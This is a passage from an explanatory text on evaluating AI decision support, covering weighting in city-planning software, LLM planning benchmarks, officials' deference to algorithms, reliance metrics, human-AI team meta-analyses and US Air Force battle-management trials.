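In the office and city scenes, people who had encountered more mistakes did not reliably report more. They may have forgotten some, since they gave their estimates after finishing each scene, and some people may have counted a recurring mistake only once. But people also reported mistakes that had not happened. In the city scene, 11 of the 24 participants thought the software had left out objects they had asked for, which it never did. It had often put buildings outside the district, where people may not have looked.

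People noticed misplaced objects more readily than misunderstood instructions. In the loft, the software misread a label for semi-transparent materials as the name of a style 20 times, and applied those materials without flagging any uncertainty. Yet people trusted the software most in the loft, rating it 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.7 in the city. The higher trust was partly deserved because the loft had the fewest mistakes, but a style is also harder to check because it has no exact target.

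An unnoticed change can make a designer drop a good option for the wrong reason. Suppose the designer asks for a wider door on the medicine cabinet, and the software also thins the insulation to make room. The new version fails its cooling test, and the designer concludes that wide doors don't work. Chen and Kristensson recommend that software highlight the objects it is about to edit when a request covers many of them, and check the actual scene before each exchange instead of relying on its earlier output. They have not yet tested either idea. A design tool could also keep the old version beside the new one and list every difference between the two files. An ordinary program should compile that list, because the model's own summary may leave out a change it made by mistake.

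## City planning and other decisions made by groups

A town choosing where to build homes has to consider thousands of people who want different things, whereas the designer of the cool box had one client, who could say whether a cabinet on the pharmacy wall was a better idea. If the whole town plans with one tool, somebody has to decide whose aims to include, and anyone who disagrees needs a way to challenge the result. Responsibility for mistakes is also less clear. A dispatcher who approves a bad route has plainly made a bad decision, but a council can blame its planners, who can in turn blame the model.

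City planners have specialised tools, called planning support systems, that combine maps, models and scenarios to help with tasks such as comparing sites. Their arithmetic can be quite simple, but people can still disagree about a lot.

### Three sites and three sets of weights

Suppose the courier firm's town needs new homes and its planners have found three possible sites.

| Site | New homes | Average trip to the centre | Green space lost |
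|---|---|---|---|
| Rail yard | 200 | 10 minutes | None |
| Riverside | 400 | 15 minutes | 6 hectares |
| Farmland | 600 | 30 minutes | 10 hectares |

The software can't add homes to minutes, so it converts each measure to a scale from 0 for the worst site to 100 for the best. Riverside scores 50 for housing, because 400 is halfway between 200 and 600. It scores 75 for travel and 40 for green space. The software then multiplies each score by a weight that says how much the measure matters, and adds the results. If housing counts for 50%, travel for 30% and green space for 20%, riverside's total is:

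0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.2 × 40 = 55.5

| Weights for housing, travel and green space | Rail yard | Riverside | Farmland | Recommended site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 50 | 55.5 | 50 | Riverside |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 40 | 53 | 60 | Farmland |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 60 | 54.5 | 40 | Rail yard |

Moving ten percentage points from one weight to another is enough to change the recommendation to either of the other sites, even though the facts about the sites are the same in every row. A housing charity and a riverside dog-walking group could agree on all those facts and still get different recommendations from the same software if they chose different weights.

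Adding a site to the list of candidates can also change the recommendation. Suppose the new site is a disused airfield with room for 400 homes, a 50-minute trip and a loss of six hectares of green space. It matches riverside on homes and green space but is far worse on travel, so nobody would choose it. Yet with the weights in the first row, adding it switches the recommendation from riverside to the farmland, by 65 points to 59. The worst trip is now 50 minutes instead of 30, which raises the farmland's travel score from 0 to 50. Travel still has a weight of 30%, but a minute of travel now counts for as much as six homes instead of 12.

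A council can avoid this by setting the lowest and highest values of each scale before anyone proposes a site. It could also ask people how many homes they would give up to make a trip one minute shorter, which is easier to argue about than a percentage.

The software can also show how much its recommendation depends on the weights. Across all possible combinations of the three weights, the rail yard wins in about 69%, the farmland in 21% and riverside in 10%. Many of those combinations are extreme, such as giving housing no weight at all, so the percentages don't make the rail yard the right choice. But councillors who saw only the recommendation for riverside wouldn't know how easily different weights could change it.

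### Priorities inside a map of Austin

Choices like these can be harder to see in real models. *AI-in-the-Loop Planning for Transportation Electrification* (Choi, 2025) mapped the best places for public car chargers in three counties around Austin, Texas. The map combined layers such as population density, traffic, income and distance to an electrical substation. Urban areas, rural areas and the strip along the main highway each had their own list of factors, following guidelines from a national laboratory.

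The combined map favoured land near the highway, and Choi found no highly suitable site in the rural areas. This may be partly because the rural list gave higher scores for dense population and heavy traffic, which rural areas lack. Choi also cites research showing that American neighbourhoods near such highways already have 2.7 times as many public chargers as others, and 5.3 times as many fast ones. A model that scores sites higher for being near the highway can widen that gap, even if its designers care about fairness.

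Choi then used an AI image classifier to find car parks that could hold chargers, which narrowed the search and turned up some new sites. Another model was trained to predict the finished map directly from a satellite photograph, using 103 pairs of images for training and testing. On new images, its maps scored 0.82 for similarity to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match, though some missed suitable land. Choi suggests that models like this could give rough estimates to rural regions and tribal nations that can't afford a full study. That would save money, but it would also build in Austin's priorities, because users can't change how much weight the model gives each one. The work is a demonstration by one researcher, and no planners or residents tested it. Choi proposes giving residents simple tools for auditing such results.

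### Why planners left the software alone

Researchers have built planning support systems for decades, but planners have made little use of them for much of that time. *Do Planning Support Systems Improve Planning?* (te Brömmelstroet, Pelzer and colleagues, 2013) quotes an influential verdict by Vonk from 2006 that the systems were "far too generic, too complex, too inflexible". Vonk also found that they were designed around the technology rather than the planners' problems, and relied on a strict kind of rationality that didn't suit most planning work.

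*Planning First, Tools Second* (Jiang, Geertman and Witte, 2022) describes similar obstacles for newer systems. Planners often lack the training to use them, and small academic teams build some of them with little input from planners or residents. In a survey by the same researchers, 268 people reported that planners use the systems widely. But the respondents belonged to a research community devoted to computers in planning, so they probably know more about the successes than an ordinary planning office does.

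The same pattern appears in AI research. Sanchez, Shumway and colleagues (2022) reviewed work on zoning, transport and other planning tasks in *The prospects of artificial intelligence in urban planning*, and found many technical papers that barely mentioned planners. One paper proposed an elaborate method for drawing the boundaries of nature reserves, but included little about planners beyond the advice that experts should decide the weights, even though the choice of weights can determine the result, as it did in the housing example.

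### An hour in Rotterdam harbour

Low use would matter less if the systems did little to improve planning. Most of the evidence came from single case studies without a comparison group, so in November 2012 te Brömmelstroet and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 78 planning students in Amsterdam, in 13 groups of six. Each student played a specialist, such as a transport planner, an urban designer or a noise expert. The groups had an hour to improve a flawed design for a site in Rotterdam's old harbours.

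Six groups of students worked with blank plans at a table. Seven used Urban Strategy, a system that real planners had used for the same area. It showed the site on a large touch table and could calculate within minutes how a change would affect traffic, noise, air quality, costs and more. Two operators ran the software and a moderator led the discussion. The students then rated their session, and two planning researchers rated the plans without knowing which groups had used the system.

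| Average rating, out of 7 | Without the system | With the system | Chance of a gap this large if the system made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: we reached agreement | 5.73 | 6.17 | 2.5% |
| Students: the result is credible | 5.10 | 5.61 | 3.3% |
| Students: we communicated well | 5.39 | 5.39 | 99.5% |
| Students: we understand each other's views | 5.07 | 5.29 | 30% |
| Raters: the plan is novel | 3.25 | 2.50 | 10% |
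| Raters: the plan would work | 3.58 | 3.13 | 30% |
| Raters: the plan links actions to results | 4.33 | 3.67 | 3.3% |

Students who used the system agreed more and were more confident in their plans, but the outside raters tended to score those plans lower. The drop in overall quality could easily be chance. The one clear drop, in the last row, could also be chance, because the raters' scores allowed about a dozen comparisons. Still, there is no sign that the extra confidence came from better plans. A council that evaluated such a workshop by asking participants whether it went well would have judged it a success.

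The software may not have caused the agreement. Only the groups with the system had a moderator, and te Brömmelstroet and colleagues observed that the moderator and operators seemed to matter most. The unsupported groups had to organise themselves, while the others were more passive and followed the moderator's lead. The software itself probably did help students understand what caused the site's problems, since those who used it rated their understanding 0.75 points higher. The comparison also leaves out one group whose session with the system went badly wrong. That is reasonable when testing what working software can do, but it doesn't show what a town would get from buying the system, because some of the town's sessions would also go wrong.

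Students acting as air-quality specialists felt better able to propose changes from their own point of view with the system than without it (6.63 against 5.25), while those acting as urban designers felt less able to play their part (4.33 against 5.50). Urban Strategy calculates air quality but not whether a square would be pleasant to sit in. Each group had only one person in each role, so these results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. If they hold up, a tool can shift influence towards people who care about what it measures.

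Other workshops suggest that groups use such tools for some tasks but not others. Te Brömmelstroet and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 22 student groups chose sites with computer support, and the maps played a very limited part in their decisions. In *Mapping the use of planning support in a strategy making session* (2018), participants often used simple models and sketches to identify issues, but discussed the project's objectives in depth without any tool.

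### What language models know about planning

Unlike these systems, which calculate, a language model can draft the report and the case for a site. In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 25 models handle professional planning knowledge, using 405 questions they built from planners' qualifying exams and university courses, with versions for China and the United States. The paper measures the models against professional standards, and planners helped check the questions and judge the answers, but it reports no scores for human planners on the same test.

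Average scores hardly differed between the four areas of knowledge: 69.3% for drawing on other disciplines, 68.8% for law and governance, 67.6% for planning principles and 65.6% for planning practice. They differed far more between the five levels of thinking the questions were meant to test.

| Intended level | What the model had to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Pick the one correct answer | 89.6% |
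| Understand | Pick every correct statement from a list | 55.3% |
| Apply | Solve a planning problem | 76.2% |
| Analyse | Judge whether a claim is valid | 81.8% |
| Evaluate | Supply the right technical term | 37.9% |

The low score for understanding may have a simpler explanation than the one Deng and colleagues emphasise, which is the format of the questions. If a model judges single statements correctly 86% of the time, it will get a question with four statements and no partial credit right only about 55% of the time. Deng and colleagues argue instead that seemingly simple planning concepts depend on institutions and history in ways that models fail to grasp. The lowest score doesn't show poor judgement, because those questions ask for terminology, such as the name of a theory of how cities grow.

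American models scored 13.6 points higher on average on the American questions than on the Chinese ones. Deng and colleagues attribute this gap to the models' training data, but three of the eight models account for most of it, and the other five average a gap of about three points. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 97.5% on American recall questions and 40.7% on Chinese ones, where much smaller models scored above 90%. A technical fault seems at least as likely to explain its low score as a lack of knowledge.

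Most of the 25 models were small ones that an agency could run on its own computers, and none was close to the best models of 2026. The stronger ones among them did much better. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 91.1% on the American questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 86.4%.

Planners can learn more about what to check from the written answers. Deng and colleagues describe models that invented regulations by blending the rules of different places or periods, and others that confused related theories. Experts also found that the answers lacked a sense of local politics and of what a council could carry out. A made-up rule is particularly dangerous in a group because the one person who knows the local code may not be in the room. However, the example in the paper's main text is weak because it shows a tiny model accepting a false statement about Chinese towns, not inventing a rule.

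Models also avoided taking sides. When a request for a zoning exception involved a conflict between a neighbourhood's character and affordable housing, they typically listed the considerations and concluded that the decision should balance everyone's interests. Deng and colleagues count this as a failure, because a planner has to recommend something. But a model that did choose would be applying its own weights without any democratic authority to do so. It would be more useful for the model to show which site follows from which priorities, as the table of weights does, and leave the choice to people who are accountable for it.

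### Do officials defer to the software?

In June 2026 the government opened Extract, a tool that turns old planning documents into usable data, to every council in England. It makes no recommendations, and officers check everything it produces. About two-thirds of its outputs needed only minor edits, according to *Extract is here* (2026), a post by MHCLG Digital, the housing ministry's digital team. According to the ministry's blog *Digital Planning*, Extract takes two minutes on average to do a job that can take officers up to two hours. Comparing an average with a maximum overstates the usual saving, and officers still have to check the results. Even so, converting documents is a sensible first use of AI in planning because a person can compare the data with the original.

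A second tool, Augmented Planning Decisions, is much more directly involved in the decision. Eichler (2026) reports in *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* that it sorts and summarises householders' applications and gives the officer an initial assessment to consider. Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils have tested the prototype. The target is to cut the average processing time from eight weeks to four. In the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026), ministers said they expected to add up to ten councils later in the year and begin a national rollout in 2027 if the trials went well.

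The ministry says that officers remain the key decision makers. Whether that protects applicants depends on how officers respond to a wrong assessment. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, using predictions of how well teachers would perform. Participants saw a prediction that contradicted other evidence and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from the algorithm. This doesn't support the idea that people give a computer's advice special weight, though they could still follow bad advice from both sources equally often.

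In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning acceptance of advice that fits existing beliefs. It did not appear when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. However, *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) found that officials who deal directly with the public trusted AI recommendations more when these confirmed their own professional judgement.

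Selective adherence is easy to miss in a council's records. Suppose the software recommends refusing 100 equally weak applications, 50 of them from landlords whom an officer distrusts. The officer accepts 45 of the recommendations against those landlords but only 30 of the other 50. The overall acceptance rate is 75%, so the officer looks suitably independent of the software. The council would see the problem only by comparing how often the officer accepts recommendations on similar applications from different kinds of applicant. Groups can also accept advice too readily when it agrees with them, as the quiz teams did in *AI, Take the Wheel*.

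### Whether the public can change the question

Supporters of these tools argue that they make planning more accessible to the public. A resident who can move a slider and see how the recommended site changes learns more about the trade-off than from a 200-page report, and can test an official's claim at home. AI can also help planners process public comments. Several English councils have tried using it to sort responses to draft local plans, as MHCLG Digital describes in *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). If officers can get through more comments, councils have less reason to discourage people from writing them.

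Critics reply that the important choices are made before residents reach the slider, when somebody picks the three sites, the three measures and the ends of each scale. Residents can choose between the rail yard and the river, but they can't suggest building flats above the supermarket car park. The list can narrow their thinking, as an example can narrow a designer's. The data may also leave people out. Sanchez, Brenman and Ye (2024), in *The Ethical Concerns of Artificial Intelligence in Urban Planning*, point out that models inherit the gaps left by census undercounts and poorly answered surveys. Sorting comments by theme can hide useful information too, because 400 letters about traffic will form a large category, while the one letter from a retired railwayman who knows what leaked into the rail yard's soil may be filed under "other" and overlooked.

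The Rotterdam experiment fits both accounts. Students with the system understood the causes of the site's problems better, and their plans were about one point less radical on the seven-point scale, though that difference could be due to chance. Comparing a tool that lets people add sites and measures with one that only lets them adjust weights would settle most of the argument, but none of these studies did so.

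The order of events is the easiest thing to change. A council could let residents propose sites and say what matters to them before showing them any software, since people in the 2018 workshop were able to discuss their objectives without it. The planners would then add the new sites and measures to the model, and publish which weights favour which site. An AI summary of comments could list every objection that only one person raised, so that an officer reads each of them in full.

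The council should also state who is responsible for each part of the result. Planners can be responsible for the measurements, such as the 15-minute trip from riverside, and the supplier for the software's arithmetic. Elected councillors should be responsible for the weights, and should vote on them in public before they see which site wins. Otherwise they could too easily pick a site first and adjust the weights until the software ranks it first.

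## Testing whether a tool improves decisions

English councils hope that Augmented Planning Decisions, a tool that gives planning officers an initial assessment of each application, will halve their processing time. They can check this by counting the days each application takes, but they need an experiment to find out whether officers also make better decisions. Asking the officers isn't enough, because people often feel equally confident whether they have decided well or badly. Nor is counting how often officers accept the assessment, since a high rate could mean either that the tool is good or that nobody is checking its assessments.

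### Three results to compare

A test should measure how well people do alone, how well the tool does alone, and how well they do together. The courier firm could take 100 road closures from last year's records and have its dispatchers plan routes around some of them unaided and around others with the routing software. It could also score the software's routes before dispatchers change them.

If dispatchers do better with the software than without it, the tool helps them. If they also do better than the software alone, their own judgment is contributing to the result. A firm that never plans to run the software unsupervised may not bother to test it alone. But without that test, the firm can't tell whether a good result came from careful checking or from a good tool whose output people rarely changed.

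Some of the recommendations must be wrong, and the researchers have to know which ones. Otherwise a dispatcher who approves everything gets a perfect score. Three measures then describe the results:

- the over-reliance rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept
- the under-reliance rate, which is the share of right recommendations that people reject
- joint accuracy, which is the share of all cases that end with a good plan

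Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right.

| | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the software | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Accepted by dispatchers | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Rejected by dispatchers | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Rejected and replaced with a good plan | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Cases that end with a good plan | 78 | 4 | 82 |

Joint accuracy is 82%, two points better than the software alone. The dispatchers corrected six of the software's 20 errors and rejected four of its 80 correct recommendations. The under-reliance rate is therefore 4/80, or 5%, but the over-reliance rate is 14/20, or 70%. A manager who saw only the joint accuracy might think that the checking works well, even though the dispatchers accepted most of the bad advice.

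The same habits would do harm with better software. These dispatchers end up with a good plan in 97.5% of cases when the recommendation is right (78 of 80) and in 20% when it is wrong (4 of 20). If a new version is right 95 times in 100, joint accuracy becomes:

0.95 × 97.5% + 0.05 × 20% = 93.6%

Dispatchers who improved the old software's results would make the new software's results slightly worse. A test should therefore report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, so the firm can repeat this calculation when the software changes. The new estimate will be approximate, because people tend to check less when mistakes become rare.

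### Seven per cent of what?

A published rate can seem reassuring because of the denominator the researchers chose. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from an image-recognition model. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%.

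One study reported an automation bias rate of 7%. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert had been right alone but gave a wrong estimate after seeing the AI's wrong one. But the 560 also include cases where the AI was right and cases the expert had already got wrong alone, and the AI could not have turned a right estimate into a wrong one in either. If, for example, the AI was wrong and the expert had been right alone in 100 cases, the rate among those cases would be 38%.

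Calculated this way, the dispatchers' over-reliance rate would be at most 14% instead of 70%, because they accepted 14 wrong routes out of 100 recommendations. The rate can never exceed the AI's error rate, so it will tend to fall as AI improves, even if people become less careful. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% is in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies, but such figures are comparable only if the systems were wrong about equally often.

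The result of a test also depends on what counts as an error. Experts moved to the AI's side of the 25% cut-off 67 times, and were right 29 times and wrong 38 times. By that measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. An estimate can become more accurate and still cross the cut-off in the wrong direction. Suppose a sample contains 30% tumour cells, and an expert estimates 45% alone and 23% with the AI. The error falls from 15 points to 7, but the estimate is now below the cut-off, so the laboratory may treat a usable sample as unsuitable. When a decision depends on a cut-off, such as a pharmacy's three o'clock closing time, a test should count how often people end up on the wrong side of it.

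The two-week gap helped the experts forget the images, but people's estimates vary from one day to the next, and no group made both sets of estimates without AI. Some of the 38 harmful switches and 29 helpful ones would probably have happened without AI. The round with AI always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

The same variation can make people look better at telling accurate AI figures from inaccurate ones than they are. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 in the expert's new estimate when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this gap would appear even if the experts never looked at the AI's figure. An expert whose first estimate was badly off by accident will probably do better the next time, which brings the new estimate closer to any AI figure that happens to be accurate.

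Half of the estimates in each round had a ten-second countdown. The experts made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. They gave the AI's figure somewhat more weight under time pressure (0.54 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1). When they went wrong by following the AI, their estimates were also further from the truth with the countdown (28 percentage points against 19), but there were so few cases that this difference could be chance.

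### Agreement without influence

Two tools can have the same acceptance rate even if one changes many decisions and the other hardly any. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues reanalysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. In all four, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final diagnosis. The studies of knee scans and spine X-rays show this difference best.

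| Measure | Knee MRI scans | Spine X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 71% | 72% |
| Answers that clinicians changed to match the AI's | 3% | 19% |
| Change in the odds of an error after seeing the advice | 6% lower | 50% lower |

The agreement rates are almost identical, but most of the agreement on the knee scans existed before the radiologists saw any advice. When the radiologists' first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they kept their own answer about seven times as often as they switched. The doctors reading spine X-rays switched about five times as often as they kept theirs.

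Campagner and colleagues' influence index measures how much agreement with the AI rises between the first and final answers, corrected for chance agreement. It was 0.27 for the X-rays and zero for the knee scans. The zero is probably a little too low, because the paper gives small positive values for every subgroup of the radiologists. The X-ray figures are imprecise because they come from seven doctors who judged 12 images each. About 12,000 of the decisions came from a study of endoscopy videos, so the averages across all four studies mostly reflect that study.

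Recording a person's first answer makes the contrast visible. If the person and the software disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, one of them must be right, and there are four possible outcomes.

| First answer | Software's advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person accepted a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person missed a correction |
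| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The bad advice misled the person |

A researcher can then calculate the share of useful corrections that people missed and the share of bad advice that misled them. These measures are stricter than the under-reliance and over-reliance rates because they leave out cases where the person already agreed with the software.

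But asking people for a first answer also changes how they behave. The veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*, for example, hardly used advice that came after their own diagnosis. A test that asks dispatchers for their own route first may therefore underestimate the influence of a product that shows its route immediately. The main test should present advice exactly as the product does and compare the results with those of people who worked without the advice. Researchers can ask for first answers in a separate, smaller test to help explain the results.

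Campagner and colleagues also combine several outcomes into one score for appropriate reliance. When a clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician becomes more confident. A radiologist who was right and completely sure cannot become more confident, so the case counts as a failure. This may partly explain why the knee radiologists scored 0.28 when the other groups scored about 0.5. The plain counts in the table above are harder to misread.

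### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality ratings, so the researchers converted each result to an effect size, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary.

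People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average joint result would beat only about 41% of the better party's solo results, where 50% would be a tie. So the tools usually helped people, but on average it would have been better to use the better of the two alone.

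People and AI together scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 above when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain on creative tasks might be, because only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that AI can take over routine parts of creative work, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then made the final choice.

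Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. One research team that Vaccaro and colleagues cite used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
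| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were good at identifying birds could apparently tell when the AI had got one wrong, but people who could barely spot a fake hotel review had no good basis for overruling the AI and lowered its score when they did. This explanation is a hypothesis from Vaccaro and colleagues. If it is right, then as AI improves, people will lower its score by overruling it on more tasks, unless they have information that the AI lacks.

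Comparing the combination of a person and an AI with the better of the two slightly understates how well the combination does. When the person and the AI are about equally good, luck helps decide which one scores higher in a given experiment, and the combination has to beat that higher score. The average also may not describe newer studies well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

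Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since run a larger analysis that covers only generative AI (2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for experiments, read them and extracted the numbers, and the agents will keep adding new experiments. By 26 October 2026 the analysis included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
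|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loss looks larger in the newer analysis, but the margins of error overlap, and the loss falls to 0.20 without eight unusual experiments. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, since smaller experiments tended to show bigger gains. A model from another company checked samples of the agents' work. Its decisions matched 90% of theirs on abstracts and 83% on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in 30 papers.

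Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The other 397 can show that people did better with AI than without it, but not whether they did better than the AI would have done alone. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments will have used models well behind the current ones. Stronger models would probably widen the gain over people working alone, but they may also make it harder for people to improve on the AI's results.

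In the 2026 results, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Their gains over people working alone were also larger when explanations were provided, whereas the 2024 analysis found no clear effect of explanations. These correlations give designers only hints, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

Planning involves both deciding, as when a dispatcher approves or rejects a finished route, and creating, which is part of building a route from the software's draft. The meta-analyses therefore give a reason to try dividing the job. For example, the dispatcher could specify which deliveries cannot be late, and the software could work out the order. The meta-analyses don't show that this would work better than the software alone, so the firm needs its own test.

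### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has compared human planners with AI in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The battle managers then try the tools on simulated problems.

In the second trial, in July 2025, the tools chose weapons for targets. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force described the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, and people took about 16 minutes to produce three. But he said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, a tool could recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.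 He thought a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future. He also thought two weeks had been too short to build in proper safeguards.

The official account sounds more positive. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people, and that a single correction would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The accounts are compatible because people under pressure also propose plans that won't work.

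Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, which is more than anyone has time to read. If 70% were valid, 90 of every 300 would be faulty. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the tools could rank their options. Battle managers would mostly see the top of the list, so a test should measure the quality of the top few options as well as the average across all of them.

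In the third trial, in September 2025, people and software each had to produce whole courses of action, such as a plan for moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's plans. People took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than a minute.

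Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given participants problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the software retained in full but people partly forgot. The company behind the best tool had reorganised all the data so its software could read them. None of the tools was ready for real operations, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

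The comparison also sets the best of several tools against people in general, which favors the software. Still, the gap between 97% and 48% is very large, and planners most need help with unfamiliar problems under time pressure. The result is good evidence that the best software could produce sound plans for these problems faster and more often than these people could.

The published figures don't measure how good the final decisions would be if people reviewed the software's plans. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a starting point. People will change a plan they treat as a starting point, and their changes could make it better or worse.

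The Air Force has the right set-up to test whether AI tools improve decisions. ExecutiveGov describes a DASH trial in which battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the prototypes. The second trial also compared people alone with people using the software. But the published figures on quality describe the software's recommendations, while those for the crews mostly concern speed. In a follow-on trial in May 2026 that linked three tools, a captain said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. A week of practice may account for some of that gain. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later trial that again compared runs with and without the tools, but gives no figures for the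 quality of the plans.

### When review makes good plans worse

The figures from the third trial show how careful a reviewer of very good software would have to be. Suppose the software produces 100 plans and 97 are good. A reviewer catches two of the three bad ones, which is impressive, but also rejects four good ones. The reviewer then writes six new plans, and 48% of them are good, as in the trial. The number of good plans at the end is:

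97 − 4 + 6 × 0.48 = 95.9

Review lowered the total from 97 to about 96, even though the reviewer caught most of the bad plans and approved nearly all of the good ones. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people who edited perfect plans similarly made them worse.

In general, let *b* be the number of bad plans that the reviewer replaces, *g* the number of good plans that the reviewer replaces, and *q* the chance that a replacement is good. Review raises the number of good plans when:

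*b* × *q* > *g* × (1 − *q*)

With *q* at 48%, the reviewer has to catch slightly more than one bad plan for every good one they reject. There are only three bad plans, so even a reviewer who catches all of them can reject at most two of the 97 good ones and still meet that ratio.

The same reviewer would be valuable if the software were weaker. If only 70 plans in 100 were good, a reviewer who caught two-thirds of the bad ones and rejected 4% of the good ones would raise the number of good plans to about 78. So a firm can't tell whether a reviewer is good or bad without knowing how good the software is, and a checking rule that worked last year may do harm after an upgrade.

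After rejecting a plan, the reviewer could tell the software what is wrong and ask it for another plan instead of writing one. Suppose the software's new plans are good 97% of the time where the reviewer had wrongly rejected a good plan, but only half the time on the two problems it had failed before. The total would then be about 98 good plans, better than either the software alone or the reviewer's own replacements. Nobody has tested this in the DASH trials, and the software might repeat its mistake. A trial could easily test it by having some reviewers write replacements and others request them.

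This calculation treats all bad plans as equally harmful. If the two bad plans the reviewer caught would have left a pharmacy without medicine, and the bad replacements only delay a few parcels, the review was worth doing. The 48% is also pessimistic for many workplaces, since it comes from people facing unfamiliar problems under stress. A dispatcher who has driven the ring road for years may replace routes much more successfully.

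### A test for the courier firm

The firm will need plenty of wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance. If dispatchers accept 14 out of 20 wrong recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If they accept 70 out of 100, the range narrows to 60–79%. The ranges should be somewhat wider if each dispatcher makes many of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Software that is wrong 5% of the time would have to make about 2,000 real recommendations to produce 100 wrong ones, so it makes sense to plant errors in simulated cases.

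Planting too many wrong recommendations would make people unusually suspicious. As a compromise, 20 dispatchers could each plan 40 closures with the software, with a wrong route recommended for six of them. That gives 120 wrong recommendations while keeping most of the advice sound. If the firm has fewer dispatchers, each could plan more closures over several weeks. Each dispatcher would also plan 40 other closures unaided. Half the dispatchers should start with the software and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition, and the firm should choose at random which closures are planned with the software.

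The best source of wrong routes is the software's own record, because real mistakes will look more plausible than invented ones. The routes should contain different kinds of mistakes, since people spot some far more easily than others. One route might use a street that is closed to vans, and another might reach the pharmacy at ten past three. The evidence against each route should be available where a dispatcher would normally look, such as the inbox or the customer's record. Otherwise, accepting the route won't show automation bias. A few extra road closures, announced on the radio but not flagged by the software, should test for omission errors.

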